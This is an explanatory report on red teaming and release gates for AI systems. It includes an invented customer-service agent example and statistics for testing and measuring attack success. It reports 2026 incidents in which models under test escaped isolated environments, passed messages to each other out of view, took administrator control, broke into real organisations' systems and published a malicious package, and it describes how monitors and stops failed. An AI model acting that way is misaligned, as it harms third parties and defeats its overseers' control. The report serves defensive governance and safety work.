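On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits.

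It originally contained no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets them out.

| Layer | Its job under the Accord | What the companies agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure models do not enter computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
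| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and make sure someone fixes the problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

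The Accord creates no legal duty, though its text leaves open the possibility that the measures will one day become law. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) lists self-policing among the Accord's terms. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which describes the agreement as nonbinding but says the December meeting "adds heft" to it. That seems fair, because a company that has not hired an auditor by New Year's Day will have missed a public deadline.

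The Accord does not specify who can stop a release. As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers has that power. The checking team and the board committee must ensure that someone fixes the problems they learn about, but a company could launch a model in March, fix it in June and still claim to have complied. The Accord also does not define how serious a problem must be to delay a launch.

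The December wording also makes the second layer less clear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying that the internal team and the auditor will "monitor model safety". In September, the internal controls were supposed to do the monitoring, and the team was supposed to check that it worked. If a company gives both jobs to the same people, they will be checking their own work.

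Banks have a similar system, called the three lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes the risk, such as a lending department, which runs its own day-to-day controls. The second is the risk managers and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge the lenders' decisions. The third is the internal auditors, who check everyone else's work and report to the board. External auditors and regulators are outside the system.

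The Accord's internal controls correspond to those of a bank's lending department, and its checking team does much of what internal auditors do. But the Accord has no clear counterpart to a bank's risk managers. In many banks, a credit officer can refuse a large loan, and the sales staff who want to make it cannot overrule the decision. An AI company that borrowed this idea would let its risk managers refuse a launch based on the red team's findings. Auditors would later check whether the company had complied with the refusals.

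The right reporting structure guarantees little by itself, though. Wells Fargo had risk managers and internal auditors while its staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. AI companies could easily repeat that mistake by filling all four layers with people who never object.

### Models held back in 2026

Leading developers have recently shown that they are willing to stop work on a model, at least when its behaviour alarms them. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained to work on long tasks. When a limited group of staff used the model, it failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. The company built new tests and a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action alone. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. Before restoring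 access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability.

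OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, draws on some of this experience to set out stages in which a model moves from research to use by staff and then to customers, with a review before each move. The July case is a good argument for the staff stage, because a model with access to a company's own systems can do damage even if only employees ever use it.

Some of the stops are automatic. OpenAI's training takes place without an internet connection, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system halts the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds. Unlike a decision made in a meeting, an automatic stop can't be delayed by argument. However, it works only for events that a machine can recognise,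 so it would not have responded to the GPT-4o testers' unease.

Anthropic held back work in November too. Eadicicco reported that it was pausing the release of advanced models to improve safety, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay in training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes the company's latest actions as voluntary first steps towards the laws the essay proposes. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that earlier in the year the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including the one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

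A company that holds back a model or a training run delays or loses sales, so the decision is better evidence of restraint than a policy document. But when a chief executive announces it, outsiders learn only that management can stop the work, not whether a red team leader could stop a release against management's wishes. Evidence of that would have to come from a case in which management wanted to launch and was overruled, and companies have little reason to publicise such cases.

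Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Anthropic's steps welcome but insufficient, and wants a pause in AI research and development followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. No company's release gate could achieve that. Amodei's essay does propose placing outside evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, which is directly relevant to release gates. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators, who could see whether the company follows its own rules, but this access would not by itself let them stop a launch.

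### A written gate for a customer-service agent

A company that doesn't build frontier models can settle most of these questions in two pages. In this invented example, a phone company has built a customer-service agent that can answer questions, grant credits of up to $50 and move a phone number to a new SIM card. Its managers signed the rules for deciding whether to release the agent before testing started, and the red team then recorded three findings.

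| | Agent moves a number to a stranger's SIM card | Agent grants credits against policy | Agent gives wrong shop opening hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 3 of 60 attempts | 12 of 60 attempts | 15 of 60 questions |
| Rating | High | Medium | Low |
| Owner of the fix | Head of account security | Head of billing | Manager of shop data |
| Deadline | Before launch | 30 days after launch | 90 days after launch |
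| Retest | No success in 300 attempts, plus new variants | No more than 10 successes in 200 attempts | No more than 2 errors in 60 questions |
| Who may grant an exception | Chief risk officer, who must tell the board committee | Head of customer service | Product owner |
| Who signs for residual risk | Chief risk officer | Head of customer service | Product owner |

The most serious finding has the lowest success rate, and the product owner asks for a rating of medium because the attack fails 95 per cent of the time. But a thief can keep trying, and one who controls a customer's number may be able to get into the customer's bank account. Under the rules, the red team proposes the rating and the chief risk officer settles any dispute within two working days. The launch stays blocked in the meantime, and the rating remains high.

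Engineers first instruct the agent to refuse suspicious transfers, and all 60 of the red team's new attempts fail. That is encouraging but not enough, because if 5 per cent of attacks still worked and the attempts were independent, 60 failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. With the same confidence, 300 failures in a row would rule out success rates above roughly 1 per cent, but at 1 per cent a gang would still steal about ten numbers in every thousand attempts. So the company moves the decision from the model to the SIM system, which will refuse any transfer without a code sent to the customer's current phone. People who have lost their phones must show identification in a shop.

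The fix takes six weeks to build, and the launch is two weeks away. The product owner asks for an exception to launch before the fix is ready. A request must give the reason, the temporary protection and an end date. The chief risk officer refuses to launch with the flaw but agrees to launch the rest of the product with SIM transfers switched off, so that human staff handle them. When the code check is ready, the red team makes its 300 attempts and none succeeds. The chief risk officer signs to accept the remaining risks, such as a thief who has also stolen the customer's phone, and the company switches the feature on.

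Three weeks after launch, a new check has cut the success rate of attempts to get undue credits from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, or 8 of 200 attempts. If 500 customers a month try, the company loses at most 500 × 0.04 × $50 = $1,000 a month, down from $5,000. The head of customer service, whose budget covers the loss, signs for the remaining risk for six months. That manager could not have signed for the SIM finding, because customers would have borne the loss, and the same principle would stop most product owners from approving harm to other people.

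A minor finding, such as wrong opening hours, needs no meeting. But if the deadline passes without a fix or a signed extension, its rating goes up one level, so a team cannot get rid of small problems by ignoring them.

Two more rules deal with the objections raised earlier. The company fixes the length of the test in advance, so the red team can't delay the launch indefinitely by looking for one more flaw. Any tester may also record a doubt they can't explain, such as the feeling some people had that GPT-4o was slightly off. The red team then has three working days to design a test for it before the launch decision.

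Passing the gate once is not enough, because the agent will change and so will the people using it. The company tests again when:

- the supplier updates the underlying model, however small the update;
- anyone changes the agent's standing instructions, which matter more than they seem to (an OpenAI model designer quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* said the GPT-4o update launched with a system message that had unintended effects);
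- the agent gets a new tool, a higher credit limit, a new language or a new group of customers;
- disputed credits or transfers rise above a set weekly number;
- a customer suffers serious harm, or someone publishes an attack on a similar product;
- a signature for residual risk expires.

Frontier developers use some of the same signals. Under its governance framework, OpenAI assesses risk partly through monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. The phone company starts its retest by repeating the attacks behind all the old findings, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, and then looks for new ones.

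As part of the gate, the company also names two people, one of them always on call, who can switch the agent off without asking the product owner. It keeps the previous version ready and twice a year practises restoring it. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o across its whole service, and a phone company that has never rehearsed could easily take longer.

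## Staff, time, automated tools and safe test environments

There is no accepted standard for how much testing is enough. The phone company's red team made 300 attempts on the SIM flaw before the chief risk officer would sign off, but another company might have stopped at 60 or gone on to 3,000.

Companies also disagree about how much of the testing they can automate. Microsoft's red team relies heavily on automation, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn against using it to replace people. By contrast, OpenAI predicted in August 2026 that models would soon drive most security work, including defence against other models.

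### Staff and hours

The figures that Microsoft and OpenAI have published are a poor guide to what a programme costs. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft count operations and products but not the hours spent on them. OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o and gave outsiders access to its o1 models for about six weeks, from early August to mid-September 2024, but neither figure is a measure of the work done. If 100 people work five hours each, that is 500 hours, which three full-time testers could do in about a month.

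Repairs can take more people than testing. In spring 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI says securing its research systems that summer brought "great cost and delays", but does not say how much it spent.

If the retailer runs four operations a year, each with two testers for three weeks, the testing takes 24 person-weeks. If planning, retesting and writing reports take as long again, the total is 48 person-weeks, or about one full-time job, not counting the time engineers spend on fixes.

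One person is unlikely to have all the necessary skills, but a small company doesn't need to employ a specialist in each.

| Skill | What it is for | Where a small company can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the product and its customers | Choosing which harms to test for and rating the findings | Its own staff, including people who handle complaints |
| Software security | Finding flaws in the databases and tools around the model | The IT department, or a penetration testing firm hired for a few weeks |
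| Programming and statistics | Running repeated tests and interpreting the results | One engineer with free tools |
| Specialist knowledge, such as medicine | Judging whether an answer is dangerous | Experts paid by the day |
| Languages and culture | Finding failures that English-speaking testers would miss | Staff who speak the language, or contractors |

A company should judge in-house how serious the red team's findings are. A contractor can show that an AI assistant leaks addresses, but someone who knows the customers must decide how much that matters.

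The retailer may not need to run every test in every language. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, then tested them in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. The retailer could therefore start with a sample of its tests in Polish instead of repeating all of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold for languages with less text to train on, and a translated test will still miss harms specific to a culture.

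Several retailers could also pay one expert to write a set of tests for each to run on its own assistant. That would save money, but a shared set is a benchmark, so each retailer would still need some red teaming of its own.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a failure has probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, a team needs enough attempts to bring that figure down to 0.05:

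*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If a failure has a small probability *p* of occurring on each independent attempt, testers need about 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts, that is about 3,000 attempts.

| True failure rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time by hand, at 5 minutes each | Failures in a million conversations |
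|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.4 hours | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours | 100 |

A single tester could do the third row in just over six weeks, but the fourth would take more than a year. Testing for ten kinds of failure in five languages would mean 50 combinations, and 3,000 attempts at each would total 150,000. No company will make that many attempts by hand, which is the best argument for automation.

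Serious failures can be rare. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, or one in 23,501. At that rate, a company that did 3,000 runs would have only a 12 per cent chance of seeing at least one such break-in, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance.

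However, those six runs were not independent. Four came from the same exercise, in which the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. More runs help only if they include the conditions in which the failure occurs, so another 100,000 runs of other exercises would not have exposed this coincidence. One person could have found it by looking up the name.

Attackers weaken the guarantee further because they don't try things at random. Suppose a model always refuses 999 wordings of a request and always complies with one other. A tester who picks wordings at random will correctly find that the model complies about once in a thousand attempts, but that rate doesn't predict how often attackers will succeed. An attacker learns from each refusal, finds the wording that works and posts it on a forum, and everyone who reads the post can then succeed every time.

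Theory gives a reason to expect such wordings to exist. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will bring it out. Testers cannot rule out such a prompt, however many of their attempts fail to find one.

The 3,000-attempt rule is therefore useful for accidents that happen to ordinary users, if the test inputs resemble what those users type. For deliberate attacks, a company learns more from how long skilled people tried, what access they had, and whether they were still finding new problems when they stopped. The retailer could budget for ten days of testing by skilled attackers, and five more if the last two days produce a serious new finding.

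### What PyRIT does and what people still do

A tester using PyRIT, Microsoft's free toolkit, starts by giving it a goal, such as getting the retailer's assistant to reveal an address. PyRIT can use stored prompts or have a language model write variations on them. It can change the prompts' form, send them to the target, carry on a conversation and score the replies, including images. The team can repeat the test often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. Users can also write their own additions if PyRIT lacks a technique or can't connect to a product.

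People still choose the goal, plan attacks that combine several parts of a product, and judge the answers that a language model can't. Microsoft says that tests in less widely used languages also need people.

Some of the work left to people is plain labour. For its gender-bias test, Microsoft's team labelled 50 images by hand for each prompt. With a sample that small, if 40 of the 50 images of a boss showed a man, the true share could be anywhere from about 70 to 90 per cent. That is enough to show a strong bias, but not to tell whether a fix had reduced it by five percentage points.

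Automatic scoring also makes mistakes, which add to the team's work. Suppose a scorer misses one failure in five. A true failure rate of one in 1,000 then looks like one in 1,250, and the team needs about 3,750 attempts instead of 3,000. If the scorer also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, those attempts will produce about 37 false alarms and three real failures. Somebody has to read all 40 flagged answers, which is still far less work than reading 3,750.

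OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) compares human and automated red teaming on scale and variety. Automated systems easily produce large numbers of attacks, but at that time they tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that didn't work. OpenAI tried to correct this by using one model to generate forbidden requests and training another to get ChatGPT to comply with them. The second model was rewarded both for succeeding and for making attempts that differed from its earlier ones.

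Neither Microsoft's account nor OpenAI's gives a success rate or a cost per finding for people and machines attacking the same target. The two accounts are good evidence for dividing the work between people and machines, but not for claiming that either is better overall. OpenAI says that the UK's AISI divided the work, using both manual and automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring, and that these jailbreaks were then used to measure and improve the monitoring.

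The weakness that OpenAI described in 2024 has since shrunk, at least in computer security. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had used its strongest models to attack its own test environments. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate. Anthropic's automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with bug bounty participants that same month, also suggests progress.

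Both of these tasks suit machines because a program can check success fairly easily, for example by testing whether a model has reached the internet. Checking whether a chatbot has made a grieving person feel worse is much harder for a program, and a system can't learn to produce a result it can't detect. So a company should first automate tests whose results a computer can verify, such as whether the retailer's assistant has printed another customer's address.

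Adding a human reviewer does not guarantee a correct judgement either. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed training tasks in use longer than they should have been. One of its newer monitors, run on the record of a real break-in, also missed the break-in because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. Sensible precautions are to have a second person check a sample of the dismissed warnings and to have some monitors judge only the model's actions.

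### Testers who work with disturbing material

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material. They say teams need mental health support and procedures that let members stop when they have to. Microsoft's team uses and contributes to research on wellbeing, but the paper doesn't report how many testers have suffered harm or whether the protections worked.

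Content moderators face the same risk. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Red teaming may be worse, because testers have to write the disturbing requests as well as read the answers. Microsoft's testers, for example, have played someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended to harm themselves. Keeping up such a role for a whole conversation is probably harder than glancing at a post and deleting it.

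An automated scorer can reduce how much testers have to read by handling the obvious cases. But it leaves them the ambiguous and specialised ones, so a tester could read less and still find the day more upsetting, which a count of pages or hours wouldn't show.

A small company can copy the main protections cheaply. It can tell people what a job involves before they accept it, let them refuse a topic without giving a reason, limit the hours spent on the worst material, and blur images until a tester chooses to see them. Contractors need the same terms as staff. A tester paid for each finding loses money by taking a break, so hourly pay is safer for this work.

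### How models under test broke into real systems

A hacking test can be far more dangerous than the product, because testers tell a model to attack something and give it many hours to work with its usual safeguards off. OpenAI later measured how readily its models compromised infrastructure during one such test, and found that this tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

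In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. They were looking for the answers to the test. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, ran code on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's staff had received several warnings, which OpenAI set out in a technical report in August:

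- In late May, an internal team saw models leaving messages for each other in a shared software service and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that models had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. The leaders in charge of incident response did not realise how significant the messages between models were.
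- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed. The next day models were online again, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July, another alert led to an investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected its models with the break-in, which Hugging Face had already made public.

The models exploited flaws that nobody had known about, so better software maintenance alone would not have prevented this. The organisational failure was that different people saw different parts of the problem and nobody was responsible for putting them together. Staff could also keep a suspicious test running until someone made a case for stopping it. OpenAI stopped the tests 23 days after the June alert.

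OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found the six runs. They made up three incidents, all in test environments built by the testing firm Irregular. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, they did. Neither company had checked every connection beforehand or watched the logs as the tests ran.

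In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran before it was removed about an hour later. Anthropic had to tell the affected organisations itself, and the first two it reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security with help from the 150 reassigned engineers, but it admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Similarly, a model that Meta was developing hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured a test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a news story on the congressman's website.

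Anthropic's first automated search of its records missed a set of transcripts, and in September the company disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in that set. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million (about 2 per cent) that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious. The one-in-23,501 figure is therefore the rate for the first set of records only.

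In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. In a simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. Better training appears to help, but a test environment has to be safe even when the model behaves badly.

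### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then built a filter that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the filter detects either, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and had its models look for ways out.

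Outside firms that test unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. Most of these practices correspond to something that went wrong in 2026.

| Practice | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Block the internet by default and check the isolation before every evaluation | Irregular's environments had connections that neither company knew about |
| First have the model try to escape, under close human supervision | OpenAI's models found unknown flaws in the software around them |
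| Confirm that the task has a solution | An Anthropic research model couldn't reach its intended target and scanned about 9,000 others |
| State which targets and actions are allowed, and tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none | Models treated real systems as part of the exercise |
| Monitor the run live and end it if the model goes outside the agreed scope | The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours |

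Any company can check that a task has a solution, since this takes little more than an engineer's time. A model that can't complete its task in the intended way is more likely to try another, and OpenAI names impossible tasks as one cause of its July incident.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. Its most useful organisational change was to the rule for alerts. If monitoring suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed proof that the test was harmless before letting it continue.

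The new arrangements failed in one respect within five weeks. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that on 20 September a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network filters. Monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the model's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop didn't work, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, the run continued after it for about five times as long as it should have.

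OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and said it would never resume training one model. It added two independent layers of blocking and set up a central "Control Room", which enforces a 35-second limit on stopping a research job. 日本時事新聞 explains that the stop acts on the computers that produce the model's output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop into a program. The models' output also stops if the Control Room breaks down.

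These changes deal well with September's problem, in which staff knew about the breach but the stop failed. They would have helped less with June's, because a 35-second stop only helps once somebody decides to use it. The 30-minute rule matters more for June's problem, and OpenAI will have to show that its staff follow it when a stop would interrupt an expensive training run.

The retailer's assistant is very unlikely to break into another company, but a careless test could still do harm. If an engineer left PyRIT running overnight against the live system, the assistant could issue thousands of real refunds or email real customers. The red team needs a copy of the order system filled with invented customers, and a refund tool that can't reach the bank. Before each operation, someone should try to send a payment and an email from the copy and confirm that both fail.

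## What to record and whom to show it

The phone company's chief risk officer was able to refuse to launch the customer-service agent with the SIM flaw because the red team had written down what it tried and how often it worked. Two years later, the officer, the testers and the model may all have changed, and an auditor or a court will have only the written records. A company that starts before any law applies can choose what to record. It should decide this before the first operation, because much of the information can't be recovered afterwards.

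### Four records

Four records are enough for most programmes. The red team writes a test plan before each operation, a finding record for each failure it demonstrates, and an operation report at the end. Whoever controls the release gate records the release decision.

| Record | Field | Question someone may ask later |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Threat model | Why did the team test this and not something else? |
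| | Version, accounts and data in scope | Did the team attack what customers would get? |
| | Definition of failure, judge and cut-off score | Did anyone move the line after seeing the results? |
| | Number of attempts or days | Did the team stop early, or carry on until something broke? |
| Finding record | Exact version and settings | Does today's version have the same flaw? |
| | Inputs, outputs and length of conversation | Can an engineer reproduce it? |
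| | Successes and attempts, here and on a comparison system | Was it a fluke, and is it new? |
| | Severity and any dispute about it | Who thought it was serious, and who disagreed? |
| | Owner, deadline, fix and retest | Did the repair work? |
| Operation report | Work done, compared with the plan | What did the team leave out? |
| | Tests that found nothing | How much does a clean result prove? |
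| | Testers' skills, hours and access | Could a better attacker have done more? |
| Release decision | Version approved, with conditions | Did the company launch what it had tested? |
| | Open findings and residual risk | What did the company know at launch? |
| | Decision-maker, reasons and objections | Who decided, and why? |
| | Events that reopen the decision | When should the company have tested again? |

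The definition of failure needs the most care. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, describes how Snap paid outside hackers to test its image tools. Snap first gave them about a hundred descriptions of images to try to produce, all based on content its rules prohibit, which left little room to argue about what counted as a failure. Salesforce has testers, product managers and engineers agree on a glossary, because people on one project often use the same word to mean slightly different things. Salesforce also records where test data came from, how old it is and what use it was meant for.

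The length of the conversation matters because companies use it to decide which failures to fix. An expert told Ofcom that a firm is less likely to act on a failure that takes more than 20 exchanges to produce, since ordinary users rarely have conversations that long. That reasoning holds for accidental harm but not for deliberate misuse, because a thief who wants a customer's phone number will be willing to send that many messages.

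Some material must not go into any record. Possessing or making child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, so companies cannot directly red team for it there. People testing an image generator need instructions from a lawyer before they start, including what to do if it produces such an image by accident.

A written release decision can be short, and the phone company's could fit on one page. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives the decision (no general release), the reason (a large increase in capabilities) and the alternative (use by a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity).

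### A completed finding record

Here is the phone company's record of the SIM flaw, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | F-014, found 2 March |
| System tested | Agent build 0.9.3 with the supplier's January model, standing instructions version 14, all filters on and SIM transfers enabled, in a test copy with invented customers |
| Threat | A thief who knows a customer's name and number but has no access to the account |
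| Failure, as defined in the plan | The SIM system accepts a transfer that the customer did not request |
| Result | 3 of 60 attempts, each in a new conversation of up to 10 messages. The true rate is probably between 2 and 14 per cent |
| Comparison | 2 of 60 with the supplier's previous model, so going back to it would not help |
| Judge | The SIM system's log. A second tester read all three successes and ten of the failures, and agreed |
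| Severity | High. The product owner asked for medium on 3 March, and the chief risk officer kept it at high on 5 March |
| Owner and deadline | Head of account security, before launch |
| First fix | New instructions. No success in 60 attempts on 9 March, which the red team judged insufficient |
| Interim measure | The agent launched on 23 March with SIM transfers switched off |
| Second fix | The SIM system requires a code from the customer's phone. No success in 300 attempts and several new variants from 20 April. All 40 honest requests went through |
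| Residual risk | A thief who also has the customer's phone. Signed by the chief risk officer on 24 April |
| Evidence | Transcripts and attack steps in a restricted folder, open to five named people |

The company keeps the attack steps in a separate folder so that it can show the rest of the record to people who don't need them. The record also includes the failed first fix, because without it a new engineer might remove the code check, thinking the instructions already solve the problem.

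### What makes a finding credible

A product's name is not enough to identify what somebody tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are still names for one model with different safeguards. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic reported that filters detect hacking requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tasks. A tester who wrote down only "Fable 5" would have recorded Opus 4.8's hacking ability as Fable 5's.

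SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a good example of how to record a finding. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, got access to several versions of OpenAI's model on 26 October. One test measured whether the model would help someone get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version refused 2.1 per cent of requests. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused 100 per cent. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every request throughout.

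SecureBio could tell that the new model had lost a layer of protection because earlier pre-release models had refused 100 per cent of the same requests with their filters off. Customers would still have used the model through the filters, but attackers sometimes get round filters, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted users.

A comparison system also shows how strongly a failed attack suggests that a new system is safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with invented rates. Suppose a team's method breaks 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of safe ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. But if the method breaks 90 per cent of both, it is equally likely to fail against either, so a failure doesn't help the team tell which kind it is facing. A high success rate therefore doesn't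 prove that a test is good, and the team has to try the method on a system it already knows something about.

The weight of a successful attack as evidence depends on how often the judge raises a false alarm. Under Kaur's formula, if a judge would wrongly report a harmful output with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the system can produce that output by 1/ε. A false alarm rate of 5 per cent gives a factor of 20. A second judge with the same rate would raise the factor to 400 if the two judges' errors were independent.

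Judges often disagree about whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two automated judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. A company gains more from adding a different kind of judge, such as a person who checks a program's verdicts, than from adding a similar one. The best evidence is a plain fact, like the phone company's transfer log.

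### Why success rates from different tests rarely compare

Red teams often summarise their work as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people compare these rates far too freely.

One published study reported success rates of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival, both against the same Llama 2 model. The new method was scored on the most promising of 392 answers to each harmful request, while the rival was scored on a single answer. With 392 tries, even a request that succeeds only 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The two rates measure different things, so the gap between them cannot show which method is better.

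The choice of judge can matter as much. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 answers, half from a Llama 2 model and half from a Llama 3 model, to eight automated judges. Depending on the judge, a model's attack success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. One judge rated Llama 2 more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 (4.4 against 1.9 per cent), largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews that Llama 3 had written. Another rated Llama 3 more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 2 (7.7 against 3.5 per cent), mostly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A human reader found little difference between the models (4.2 per cent for Llama 2 and 5.0 per cent for Llama 3). Only the second judge's gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

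The cut-off score can change the result even when the judge stays the same. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more out of 5 as harmful, the rate was 4.6 per cent, but when they counted only 5s, it was 1.3 per cent. The eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human reader had labelled harmful. The study used one human reader, English requests and two fairly old models, so the exact figures will not carry over to other tests. Judges will probably still disagree, because some count any answer that isn't a refusal and others count only answers that could plausibly do harm. Of 76 red teaming papers the study reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

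Using one judge throughout doesn't fully solve the problem, since a judge may make different mistakes on different systems. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail in half of all attempts, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. But it misses more failures in the first system and raises more false alarms in the second, so the measured failure rates are 46 and 60 per cent.

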